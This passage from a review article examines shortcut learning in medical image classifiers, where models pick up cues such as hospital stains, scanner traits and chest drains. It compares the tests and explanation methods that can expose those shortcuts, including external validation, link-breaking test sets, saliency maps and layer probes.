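Howard and colleagues then measured how much these signatures inflated the accuracy of other predictions. They trained networks to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumours, such as mutations and survival. In the ordinary test, slides from the same hospital could appear in both the training and test data. In the stricter test, each hospital's slides were either all in the training data or all in the test data. Of the 56 characteristics that networks could predict in the ordinary test, 51 had a lower AUC in the stricter one, and 20 could no longer be predicted.

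| Prediction | Ordinary test | Hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Mucinous tumour type, bowel cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

The networks mostly remained accurate at predicting characteristics that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as how abnormal the tumour cells look. Accuracy fell for some mutations but not others. Rare mutations leave few cases to test, so chance may explain some of the declines. All these networks had narrow tasks and the same kind of input, so a developer could not have used either fact to tell which of them depended on the hospital.

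The ancestry result shows how hospital and demographic shortcuts can combine. The University of Chicago was the only hospital where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Networks trained on slides from Chicago wrongly assigned African ancestry to the hospital's other patients more often than networks trained without them. The evidence is thin because only three of the 20 patients had European ancestry, but it is consistent with the networks having associated the hospital's staining with ancestry.

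A network can encode which institution a slide came from without having trained on slides. *Biased data, biased AI* used 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions in the same collection. The features of a network trained on non-medical objects were enough to identify the institution 70% of the time. The features of a network with the same structure, trained to classify cancers on these slides, were enough over 86% of the time. Much of the information about the institution therefore gets into the features whatever the task, and training on the slides may add to it.

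### What remains of Drexler's premise

Drexler's premise that a system cannot use information it never received still holds. The Parkinson's network could not have used the shape of a patient's skull, because software had removed the skull from every scan. Developers can rely on such a limit when they know exactly what they have removed.

The developers knew much less about what information they had left in. The same preparation that removed the skull left traces of 19 scanner models. Correcting a slide's colour did not hide which hospital it came from, and shrinking a chest X-ray to sixteen pixels did not completely hide the patient's race. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify which features revealed race, even after looking for them. In principle the premise limits what a model can use, but medical images give it far more to use than the developers expected.

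Knowing the task and the inputs is therefore not enough to know what information a model uses. Measurement can help once someone suspects a particular cue, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that many encoded characteristics will matter little. But fitting a probe requires a record of the characteristic for every patient, and such records are often missing. Only two of the six chest X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used included patients' race, so a developer with any of the other four could not have fitted a probe for it.

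## Which tests caught the shortcuts, and which missed them?

Developers can probe a model only for characteristics that someone recorded for each patient, so they also need tests of its answers. Researchers have used six main kinds of test set: held-out images from the same source, images from other hospitals, separate subgroups, patients matched for confounders, cases in which the shortcut leads to the wrong answer, and images with the relevant anatomy removed. COVID-19 X-ray models are the most useful case for comparing these tests, because developers built many of them in 2020, often from the same few public collections, and other researchers then tested such models in several ways.

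### The internal test

Most developers took their COVID-19 images from one online repository, where doctors around the world had uploaded them, and their other images from older collections. *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes several models built this way. For example, Narin and colleagues combined 50 COVID-19 images from the repository with 50 healthy ones from Kaggle, a website for data competitions, and reported an accuracy of 98%.

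In data like these, every sick patient comes from one source and every healthy patient from another. The formula for the AUC achievable from the hospital alone, (1 + a − b)/2, then has a = 1 and b = 0, so a model that recognised only the source would have an AUC of 1.

The sources also differed in ways anyone could see. The Kaggle images showed children. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) points out that several studies had compared COVID-19 patients averaging over 40 years old with children aged 1 to 5, whose rib cages have a different size and shape. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports that the COVID-19 films in one public repository consistently had disc-shaped markers.

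Anyone who uses an internal test to predict a model's performance assumes that future patients will resemble the held-out ones in every respect, including where their films came from. The test therefore cannot expose a model that relies on differences between those sources.

Many developers ran no other test. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for every paper from January 1 to October 3, 2020 that introduced a model for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 papers, of which 61 were relevant and well enough documented to review in detail. They judged that none of the models was fit for clinical use. (The version published in 2021, listed in Cambridge University's repository as *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine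 learning to detect and prognosticate*, counts 62 studies and reaches the same verdict.)

Of the 61 papers, 47 reported only internal tests. The developers of another model claimed an external test, but their test data included its training images. Of the 37 papers on neural networks, 26 did not report the demographics of their training and test groups, so a reader might not have known if one group were adults and the other children. The verdict concerns methods and documentation. It shows that the developers gave no good reason to think their models avoided shortcuts, but not that every model relied on one.

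### The external test

Ong Ly and colleagues trained a COVID-19 model on another public collection, with 3,616 positive films and 10,192 normal ones. Its AUC was 0.99 on held-out films but 0.64 on films from their own hospital network in Toronto. Similarly, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that recent COVID-19 models relied on confounders and looked accurate until they were tested at a new hospital. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* summarises that result and a similar one by Pedrosa and colleagues, whose models did well on films from the collection they were trained on and much worse on films from other collections.

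An external test can catch a shortcut that nobody has thought of. It is less good at showing what went wrong, because a new hospital differs from the old one in many ways at once. The Toronto test included every patient who had had a laboratory test for COVID-19, so its negative patients were people whom a doctor had seen reason to test, and many probably had some other illness. Telling them from COVID-19 patients is harder than telling healthy people from COVID-19 patients, which may explain some of the fall from 0.99 to 0.64. Accuracy can also depend on how severe the disease is. Maguolo and Nanni cite a Spanish model, by Tabik and colleagues, that was 97% accurate on severe cases, 88% on moderate ones and 66% on mild ones. A model like that would do worse at a hospital with milder cases even if it used no shortcut.

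An external test can also miss a shortcut completely if the new hospital shares the feature the shortcut depends on. Doctors everywhere use chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that identifies the condition by the drain can still score well at a new hospital.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* that a correlation found at every hospital need not stop a model from working at new ones, and may help it. Their example is that older adults have a higher risk of pneumonia. They are right about average performance, but a model that relies on such a correlation can still fail the patients who don't fit it, such as those with a collapsed lung and no drain.

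Ong Ly and colleagues cite a COVID-19 study that used data from 20 hospitals. Its model reached an AUC above 0.92 and generalized well to independent sites. They think enough varied data could overcome site shortcuts but would not help with biases the hospitals share.

### Subgroup tests and matching

A subgroup test doesn't require data from another hospital if the existing data already include the groups that matter. In the pneumonia study, calculating the AUC separately for each training hospital showed that the pooled AUC was inflated. This test can't be run on COVID-19 data like those Narin and colleagues used, because calculating an AUC requires both sick and healthy patients, and neither of their two sources included both.

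The test's main weakness is that someone has to name the subgroup and label the images for it, as a radiologist did for chest drains.

A developer can't solve this by testing every subgroup. Ten yes-or-no facts about each patient define 1,024 combinations, so a test set with 1,000 sick patients would have, on average, fewer than one sick patient per combination. Testing fewer subgroups can still produce false alarms, because if a developer compares twenty subgroups with the rest at the usual 5% significance threshold, about one will look different by chance.

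Matching compares sick patients with healthy ones who are alike in other respects. Because it uses patient records rather than the image, it can expose a model that relies on scanner noise no person could see, provided the records name the scanner. It fails when the matching leaves out the relevant fact, as happened in the hip fracture study when patients were matched on age and sex alone.

Matching also works only if the groups overlap to some extent. A three-year-old can't be matched with a 45-year-old COVID-19 patient, and in the data of Narin and colleagues no healthy patient came from the COVID-19 repository. Developers who tried to match on age or source would have had no patients left, but that would at least have warned them that the groups didn't overlap.

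### Test sets that break the link

A more direct method is to test the model on patients for whom the shortcut does not work. A developer can remove the link between the feature and the disease by choosing test patients so that the feature is equally common in the sick and the healthy. They can also reverse the link by testing only patients who have one without the other, such as a collapsed lung without a drain or a drain without a collapsed lung. A model that uses only the shortcut has an AUC of 0.5 in the first test and zero in the second. The second test is therefore more sensitive, and it showed that the pneumothorax network relied on drains.

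Jabbour and colleagues worked with X-rays from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a hospital in Michigan. They trained a network to detect heart failure, using films chosen so that most of the patients with heart failure were 63 or older. On test films without this link between age and heart failure, the network's AUC was 0.66 (margin of error 0.54 to 0.77). A network trained in a way that discouraged the shortcut reached 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92), so the films contained better evidence of heart failure than the first network had used, though the margins of error overlap slightly.

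*SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) is a larger controlled demonstration, using breast MRI scans of more than 900 cancer patients at a single university hospital. Each scan is a stack of about 250 flat images, called slices, and the task is to identify the slices that contain a tumour. Some patients were scanned at a magnetic field strength of 1.5 tesla and others at 3 tesla. Won and colleagues built training data in which every tumour slice came from the weaker scanner and every tumour-free slice from the stronger one. They did the same for the validation data, which they used to choose the best version of each network. The test data came from 150 other patients picked at random, so it did not have this link between scanner and tumour.

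They repeated this with other features in place of the magnetic field, and trained two network designs on each version.

| Feature tied to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 0.75 and 0.76 | 0.77 and 0.81 |
| Magnetic field | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Image upside down or not | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.52 and 0.52 |
| Ethnicity | 0.85 and 0.81 | 0.72 and 0.71 |
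| Menopause | 0.85 and 0.71 | 0.71 and 0.69 |
| Type of surgery | 0.70 and 0.75 | 0.74 and 0.77 |

The networks with the best validation results were nearly useless. Won and colleagues repeated the magnetic field and orientation experiments ten times with different patients, and each time the networks scored close to 100% in validation and 50% in the test. They also note that a person cannot tell 1.5 tesla images from 3 tesla images by eye.

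The test exposed the shortcut by breaking the link between scanner and diagnosis, using patients from the same hospital as the training patients. The experiment is more extreme than real life, where the scanner seldom matches the diagnosis perfectly. But ethnicity also matched the label perfectly, and breaking that link reduced the networks' performance much less. A developer who knows that a link exists in the data still has to test whether the model uses it.

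Real cases with only the shortcut or only the disease can be scarce, so some researchers make them. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to edit real chest X-rays. They removed the signs of COVID-19 but kept the marks of the hospital, and a COVID-19 classifier still labelled the films positive. When they removed the signs of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) but kept the chest drain, a pneumothorax classifier made the same mistake.

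The image generator had also learned from films in which drains and collapsed lungs appear together, so it might remove the drain when it removes the collapsed lung. Pérez-García and colleagues therefore mark two areas on each film, one that the generator must change and one that it must leave alone. *RoentMod* (2025) describes another editing tool and reports signs of shortcut learning in current models that detect several diseases at once.

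These tests give the clearest evidence because little changes except the link between the feature and the disease, but someone must already have guessed the shortcut to design them.

### Taking the anatomy away

A researcher who doesn't suspect a particular shortcut can still test for one by removing the part of the image where the disease should be. If the model still does well, it must be using something else.

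Maguolo and Nanni tested whether a network could recognise which collection a chest X-ray came from with most of the lungs hidden. They used the 144 images then in the COVID-19 repository and three other collections: the NIH X-rays, CheXpert and the Kaggle X-rays of children. They scaled each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, then covered the middle with a black square of 300 by 300 pixels. They trained AlexNet, an early image network, on the results. It distinguished the COVID-19 images from the NIH images with an AUC of 0.93, and from each of the other two collections with an AUC of 0.99.

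Narin and colleagues had used two sources, the COVID-19 repository and the children's X-rays. A network can separate these almost perfectly with most of the lungs covered, so their model's 98% score was no evidence that it could recognise COVID-19. Maguolo and Nanni did not examine that model, so their result doesn't prove that it ignored the lungs.

Maguolo and Nanni then used the black square to check a different kind of test. They trained AlexNet to separate COVID-19 images from two of the other collections and tested it on the third. With the lungs hidden, a fair test should give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC ranged from 0.36 to 0.68, depending on which collection they held back. These results are closer to 0.5 than before, but still too far from it for the test to be trusted.

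*Mask of Truth* ran a similar test on PadChest, the Spanish collection. Networks trained and tested on films with a rectangle covering the lungs still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple formula that used only birth year, sex and the angle of the film reached 0.60. A radiology resident who read films with the lungs removed found two of the 35 cases of disease, one of them an enlarged heart that was still in view.

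Training a network on films without lungs shows only that the rest of the film predicts the label. To find out what an ordinary network uses, the researchers also took networks trained on whole films and tested them on altered ones. These networks did better on films without lungs than on films showing only the lungs. This is evidence that they use information outside the lungs, but they had seen nothing like the altered films in training, and the cut edges may have affected the scores.

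Removing the anatomy can expose a shortcut that nobody has named, but only one that lies outside the removed area. In the same study, networks trained to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, seemed to pass. Doctors diagnose it from the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye, and without the disc the AUC was 0.58 or lower. But a further test suggested that the networks were responding to the size of the disc, which alone is not a sign of glaucoma. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images, the AUC of a network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0. (The larger cut-outs also showed a rim of retina that this network had not seen before, which might have influenced it too.)

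### Estimating external performance without external data

Ong Ly and colleagues turned an extreme form of this idea into a forecast. They take whatever a model trained on films with shuffled pixels achieves above guessing, attribute it to shortcuts, and subtract it from the ordinary model's result:

estimated external AUC = internal AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5

The COVID-19 model had an internal AUC of 0.99 and a shuffled AUC of 0.80. The estimate of 0.68 was much closer than the internal AUC to the model's AUC of 0.64 in Toronto.

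Across the eleven reported pairs of training and external data, the formula's estimate of external AUC was off by about 0.05 on average. The largest error was on heart recordings, where the formula gave 0.52 and the external test gave 0.70. In the three pairs whose training data included CheXpert, the internal AUC was already within 0.05 of the external AUC, and the formula's estimate was no closer.

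The method assumes that any information left after shuffling the pixels won't help a model at other hospitals, so it can't detect a shortcut that works everywhere. Ong Ly and colleagues add that it would miss a shortcut made of shapes that leave the overall mix of light and dark unchanged. For a pneumonia model, they suggest that developers could apply the same formula after covering the lungs instead of shuffling the pixels.

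### The tests side by side

In this table, "caught" means the test result would have warned a developer of a problem. Entries marked "inferred" follow from how the shortcut works, and researchers observed the rest.

| Shortcut | Internal | External | Subgroup | Matching | Link broken or reversed | Anatomy removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19: source of the film | Missed | Caught | Impossible by source (inferred) | Impossible by source (inferred) | Caught | Caught |
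| Pneumonia: hospital | Missed | Caught, with wide margins of error | Caught | Caught (inferred) | Caught (inferred) | Caught (inferred) |
| Hip fracture: scanner and department | Missed | Depends on the second hospital (inferred) | Caught if split by scanner and department (inferred) | Missed on age and sex, caught on care | Caught (inferred) | Caught (inferred) |
| Pneumothorax: chest drain | Missed | Unexplained drop | Caught after labeling | Caught if matched on drains (inferred) | Caught | Uncertain, since the drain crosses the lung (inferred) |
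| Breast MRI: magnetic field | Missed | Depends on the second hospital (inferred) | Impossible by scanner (inferred) | Impossible by scanner (inferred) | Caught | Caught (inferred) |
| Glaucoma: size of the optic disc | Missed | Uncertain (inferred) | Caught if split by disc size (inferred) | Caught if matched on disc size (inferred) | Caught by changing the visible area | Missed |

Tests that break the link look best in the table partly because researchers design them after they suspect a shortcut. External tests and anatomy removal are the ones that can reveal a shortcut the developer didn't suspect. The table also leaves out any shortcut that every test missed, because nobody knows about it.

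### Models that tie on the internal test

Every result in the table describes particular trained models, and a developer who repeats the training may get a model that behaves differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on the internal test. Those models may still differ elsewhere.

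A small example shows how. Let s be 1 if a patient's lungs look diseased and 0 if not, and let t be 1 if the film has a text label and 0 if not. At the training hospital, every sick patient has both and every healthy patient has neither. A model gives the score

ws + (1 − w)t

where w, between 0 and 1, is how much it relies on the lungs. Sick patients score 1 and healthy patients score 0 whatever w is, so the internal AUC is always 1. At another hospital, a sick patient without a text label scores w and a healthy patient with one scores 1 − w. A model with w = 0.9 ranks the two correctly, and a model with w = 0.1 gets them the wrong way round. The training data give no reason to prefer either value, so the outcome can depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that the network starts from.

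D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in a model that detects eye damage from diabetes. They trained it ten times, changing only the random starting numbers in the last stage of training. The ten models' AUCs varied more on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the 3,712 standard test images. The smaller sample was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

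The effect was easier to measure in everyday photographs. Fifty networks trained the same way averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a network's accuracy on ordinary pictures barely predicted its accuracy on these. The evidence on skin disease is weaker. Ten models varied in accuracy within each of four skin types, but the variation was larger than chance would readily explain for only one type (p = 0.03), and one such result in four comparisons is not very surprising.

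D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, where luck in training determines whether a model relies on a shortcut, from cases in which the most accurate model on the internal test has to use the shortcut. Their example of the second is surgical ink, because it can reflect things the dermatologist knew that are not in the picture. Chest drains may work the same way, since the pneumothorax network's AUC on misaligned cases hardly changed when researchers trained it ten times. Training several versions and picking the best would not have helped there, but it might help with the eye model if the developer picks by results on an unfamiliar camera. Either way, a hospital that receives a retrained model cannot assume that the old test results still apply.

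### How much a clean result can prove

Suppose a developer has done everything right, has thought of drains, and has found 40 patients with a collapsed lung and no drain. The model catches all 40. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

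(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 40 cases the exact figure is 7.2%, so the model could still be missing about one in 14 untreated patients.

A model would have to detect about 300 cases without a miss to lower the upper bound on its miss rate to 1%. If one film in twenty shows a collapsed lung and one in five of those has no drain, a developer would have to search about 30,000 films to find 300 collapsed lungs without a drain.

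Small tests are much better at exposing a bad shortcut than at ruling out a rare failure. The CheXNet copy missed 15% of undrained cases at one threshold. A model with that miss rate would have less than a 1 in 600 chance of catching all of 40 such cases.

The bound also holds only for patients like those in the test. A test on forty undrained patients from a ward, where doctors may have left small lung collapses to heal on their own, provides no bound for patients in an emergency department.

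Safety engineers have long argued that testing alone cannot show that a dangerous failure is very rare. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of commercial aircraft, where the accepted rate of catastrophic failure is about one in a billion hours. They say that if a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. So testing an aircraft system to the required standard would take around 115,000 years.

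Medical classifiers don't need to be that reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some AI systems with a specific function may need only modest assurance, which testing might supply. By the formula above, showing a failure rate of at most one in a thousand would take about 3,000 cases without a failure. But they require the developer to draw the cases at random from the situations in which people will use the system, to know the right answer for each, and to have grounds to think that future conditions will be like past ones. Labels that software extracts from radiologists' reports do not meet the second requirement, and a new scanner can break the third. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the usual ways of benchmarking AI systems fall short of statistically valid testing.

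Aircraft engineers get around the limit by examining the design. If they have good reason to be 95% confident that a system contains no faults, n hours of testing without a failure can support a prediction for roughly 10n hours. An opaque network has no comparable design to examine, so its developers can't claim that tenfold gain.

Bloomfield and Rushby do see an advantage in a narrow task, because people can anticipate the hazards of a system with a specific function, while a general-purpose system could face almost any request. The developers of a pneumothorax detector can foresee that missing a collapsed lung is dangerous, but knowing this would not have led them to label the chest drains.

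Bloomfield and Rushby recommend pairing AI systems that nobody can inspect with a simpler, better understood guard that checks the AI's output or takes over when the AI fails. They concede that this is difficult when the guard also has to perceive the world. A guard for a pneumothorax detector would have to read the X-ray too, and if its developers trained it on the same image collections, it might rely on chest drains just as the detector does.

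## Can explanation methods reveal a shortcut nobody suspected?

The most sensitive tests of a model's answers work only after someone has guessed the shortcut. Explanation methods, which try to show what a model responded to, could suggest shortcuts to test for. So far they have been more useful for confirming suspected shortcuts than for finding ones nobody suspected.

### How a saliency map is made

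A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image, brightest where the image most affected the model's score. The simplest kind shows how much the score would change if each pixel were slightly brighter. These maps are often speckled and hard to read, so medical researchers commonly use Grad-CAM, which works on a coarser grid.

By its last layers, a network like CheXNet has reduced the film to a small grid of cells, with a list of features for each cell. Let A_k(i, j) be the value of feature k in the cell at row i and column j, and let s be the disease score. Grad-CAM first gives each feature a weight, which is the average effect on the score of a small increase in that feature:

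w_k = average over all cells of ∂s/∂A_k(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted features in each cell and sets negative totals to zero:

M(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j))

Software stretches this grid to the size of the film and colours it. A cell is bright if it contains a lot of the features that raise the score.

A small, distinctive object can stand out on such a map, as the metal tokens did in the pneumonia study, but a scanner trace spread over the whole film may not. Suppose a token covering 100 pixels adds 2 points to a model's score, or 0.02 per pixel. If a scanner trace instead adds 2 points evenly across all 50,176 pixels of a film, each pixel contributes only 0.00004. If a cloudy patch of lung covering 1,000 pixels on that film adds another 0.5 points, or 0.0005 per pixel, the patch will be the brightest part of the map, although the trace had four times as much influence on the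 score. Real networks don't add up pixels this simply, but any thinly spread cue can be obscured in the same way.

Even an accurate map shows where the model found something but not what it found, which is one reason Ghassemi and colleagues distrust such maps. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, for example, reports that removing the skull from brain scans before training improved the networks' results, but concludes that it also steered them towards brain volume. A map that highlighted the brain's outline would have looked reassuring, because brain shrinkage is a well-known sign of Alzheimer's disease.

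### Do the maps mark the right place?

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven kinds of saliency map with radiologists' outlines. They trained networks on CheXpert X-rays, and two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on the test X-rays. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings so the researchers could measure how closely experts agree.

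The study measured overlap, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. It also measured the hit rate, which is the share of cases in which the brightest point of the map, or the point a radiologist picked as most typical, lies inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap was 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. For two findings that often cover large areas of lung, its overlap was higher than the radiologists'.

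The result for "support devices", a label that includes drains, tubes and pacemakers, is the most relevant to shortcuts. The networks detected these devices with an AUC of 0.969. But on films where they correctly detected one, the brightest point of the map fell on a device only 36% of the time. A developer who used such maps to check a pneumothorax model could easily miss the drain.

A saliency map that highlights the wrong part of the film is also hard to interpret, because the model may have used the wrong part, the map may be inaccurate, or both. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult, and maybe impossible, to tell which has happened, and they advise against relying on saliency maps to judge whether a model uses the right region.

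Newer networks have the same problem. In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined a transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and passes information between them. It classified breast ultrasound images reliably, but the patches most similar to its summary of the image could lie outside the tumour. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies on the background. It might also mean that background patches had received information from patches showing the tumour.

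### Can people find a signal they weren't told about?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately built faulty models to test this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays labeled by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They altered the training images for one class by adding a hospital tag or a striped pattern, or by blurring the background. They called a model faulty if making the same change to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

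They then measured how much saliency maps resembled each other, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0.2 to 0.4 means weakly similar. On hand X-rays with the tag, four kinds of map from the faulty model had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Someone who looked at the map for a tagged X-ray could therefore have seen the problem. But the sound model's maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the same ideal map, even though that model didn't use the tag. If maps often highlight a tag that the model doesn't use, a highlighted tag is only weak evidence of a shortcut.

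A developer who doesn't know about the tag might look only at films without one. On those films, three kinds of map were only weakly similar between the faulty and sound models (similarity of 0.35 to 0.39), while the fourth was much the same for both (0.75). Adebayo and colleagues conclude that nobody would have noticed the fault from the maps. The low figures suggest that the faulty model's maps did differ, but a developer normally has no second model to compare it with. None of the four kinds of map reliably showed that a model was using the blur.

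The study also tested two other kinds of explanation. In a concept test, the user supplies example pictures of something, such as hospital tags, and software measures whether shifting the network's features towards that concept raises the score. This test detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it did poorly on the blur even when they tested for it. The other method ranks training images by how much they influenced a prediction, which helps only if the user picks a revealing image to start from.

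Finally, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible false signals and did not tell the other. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
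|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and a concept test rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, people shown saliency maps or concept tests rated it 3, one point below the sound model. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but 3 is a neutral rating and would not stop a hospital from installing the model. The participants judged photographs of dogs, and radiologists might do better with X-rays because they know which parts of the image should matter.

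*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It proposes a common scale for scoring different kinds of explanation, and argues that some may be effective at detecting unknown signals. That could be true even if people seldom notice those signals in the explanations.

### Probing one layer at a time

Souza and colleagues used probes to predict sex and scanner from the last features of a network trained to detect Parkinson's disease. Researchers can also train a probe after every layer to predict the disease. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and texture, and later ones combine these into complex shapes. Detecting a disease that is hard to see should therefore take many layers. If a probe on an early layer already predicts the disease with high confidence, the network may be using something easier to detect.

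Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) tested this idea with artificial shortcuts in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*. They trained one network to detect pneumothorax on 2,914 CheXpert films, and others on the same films with an added shortcut that perfectly matched the diagnosis, either faint noise across the whole film or a small square. They measured each probe's confidence as the distance between its output probability and 0.5.

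With the noise, confidence was far above the clean network's in the earliest layers, whereas with the squares it didn't rise much above it until the later layers. The networks had learned the shortcuts. At a threshold of 0.5, those trained with noise caught every pneumothorax on films with noise and none on films without it. Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) had earlier found, in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, that the depth at which a shortcut appears is related to how visually complex it is and how much the network relies on it.

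This method can warn of a shortcut that nobody has named, but a developer needs to know what the confidence curve looks like without a shortcut. Boland and colleagues had a network trained on clean films for comparison, but with real hospital data, nobody may know which films are clean. An early rise in confidence also doesn't identify the cue, which could be a real sign of disease that happens to be simple, such as a large white area.

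Pedersen and colleagues applied the method to real drains and scanners in 2026. They studied MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and radiology reports. They kept its image network fixed and attached 17 probes, one after each of its 16 building blocks and one at the end. They trained the probes to detect pneumothorax on NIH films, and both pneumothorax and enlarged hearts on films from PadChest, the Spanish collection.

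On the NIH films, the final probe's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This gap of 0.028 is much smaller than the CheXNet copy's 0.17, but it doesn't show that MedCLIP ignores drains. Pedersen and colleagues also had drain labels for films without pneumothorax, and appear to have compared drained patients only with other drained patients. When everyone in a comparison has a drain, a model can't use the drain to tell who has pneumothorax. Comparing undrained patients who have pneumothorax with drained patients who don't would reveal more, but the study reports no AUC for that comparison.

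The drain labels are also doubtful. The software that labeled the films without pneumothorax missed some real drains and marked a drain on 46% of the films, whereas in Munich only 12.7% of films without pneumothorax showed a tube. Differences between the patients could explain some of the gap, but the software probably marked many drains that weren't there. Other errors in the two collections included incorrect ages, a blank grey image and an X-ray of a skull labeled with lung diseases.

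All the classifiers were poorly calibrated, despite AUCs between 0.84 and 0.91. On the NIH films, the pneumothorax classifier was overconfident, though slightly less so for patients with drains. Calibration was worst for pneumothorax on PadChest, where only 82 test films showed the condition.

The layer-by-layer results are only suggestive. On the NIH films, confidence stayed low until the thirteenth building block and then rose, especially for films with pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues note that this matches the late rise with artificial squares. But a collapsed lung is also a local and fairly complex sign, so a network that ignored drains might produce a similar curve, and the study had no clean network for comparison. For pneumothorax on PadChest, confidence rose by the third block, as it might if the network were using scanner noise. But the test set had only four pneumothorax films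 from one of the two scanner makes, and that make's films also carried a printed "R". The researchers say they cannot tell from this whether the shortcut was diffuse or local.

### Comparing three models with OSCAR

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* objects to the usual practice of reading heat maps one at a time, because it assumes that people can see the shortcut. The method it proposes, OSCAR, turns maps from a whole test set into a statistic. To check whether a disease model uses patients' sex, for example, a researcher would:

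1. train two more networks, one to predict sex and one to predict the disease from data in which the disease is equally common in men and women;
2. make a saliency map of every test image for all three networks;
3. divide the maps into regions and rank the regions of each map by their average brightness;
4. take each region's median rank across all images, which gives one ranking per network;
5. use the balanced network's ranking to predict the other two rankings, and correlate what is left over.

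Suppose the balanced network ranks an area 40th in importance, the disease model under test ranks it 5th and the sex network ranks it 3rd. Both the disease model and the sex network give that area more weight than the disease seems to require, which raises the correlation. OSCAR can then map the regions that contributed most to it.

The researchers tried it on CheXpert chest X-rays, using a disease model trained to detect fluid around the lungs. In its training data, 99.5% of the women had the fluid and 99.5% of the men did not. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network design and how they divided the X-rays. The correlation fell towards zero as they added more exceptions to this pattern to the training data.

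A probe would not have revealed the difference, because it could predict sex from the disease model's features almost as well after balanced training (AUC 0.909) as after the lopsided training (0.924). OSCAR therefore seems to track the model's reliance on sex better than a probe does.

According to the paper, OSCAR needs no annotations of the shortcut. Nobody has to outline it on the films, but someone does have to suspect that sex is the shortcut and have it on record for every patient, because two of the three networks depend on those records. The method also needs aligned images, and any faults in the saliency maps carry over into its results. The result on CheXpert is still encouraging for diffuse cues. The contributing regions were spread widely over the chest, perhaps because breast tissue casts a broad shadow, and a person reading single maps might not have seen the significance of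 that pattern.

### Editing the film

A saliency map shows what a model responded to in an existing film. Researchers can instead edit the film and measure how the model's score changes, as Pérez-García and colleagues did to test for suspected shortcuts. *RoentMod* takes a more exploratory approach, adding one disease to a normal film and recording a model's scores for all the other diseases.

Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited films realistic. The researchers then tested four existing models, each of which detects many diseases, with six findings that the editing tool added reliably. Adding any one finding changed the models' scores for all the others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the score for a hernia. The six findings form 30 such pairs, and the researchers didn't have to guess in advance which pairs a model had linked.

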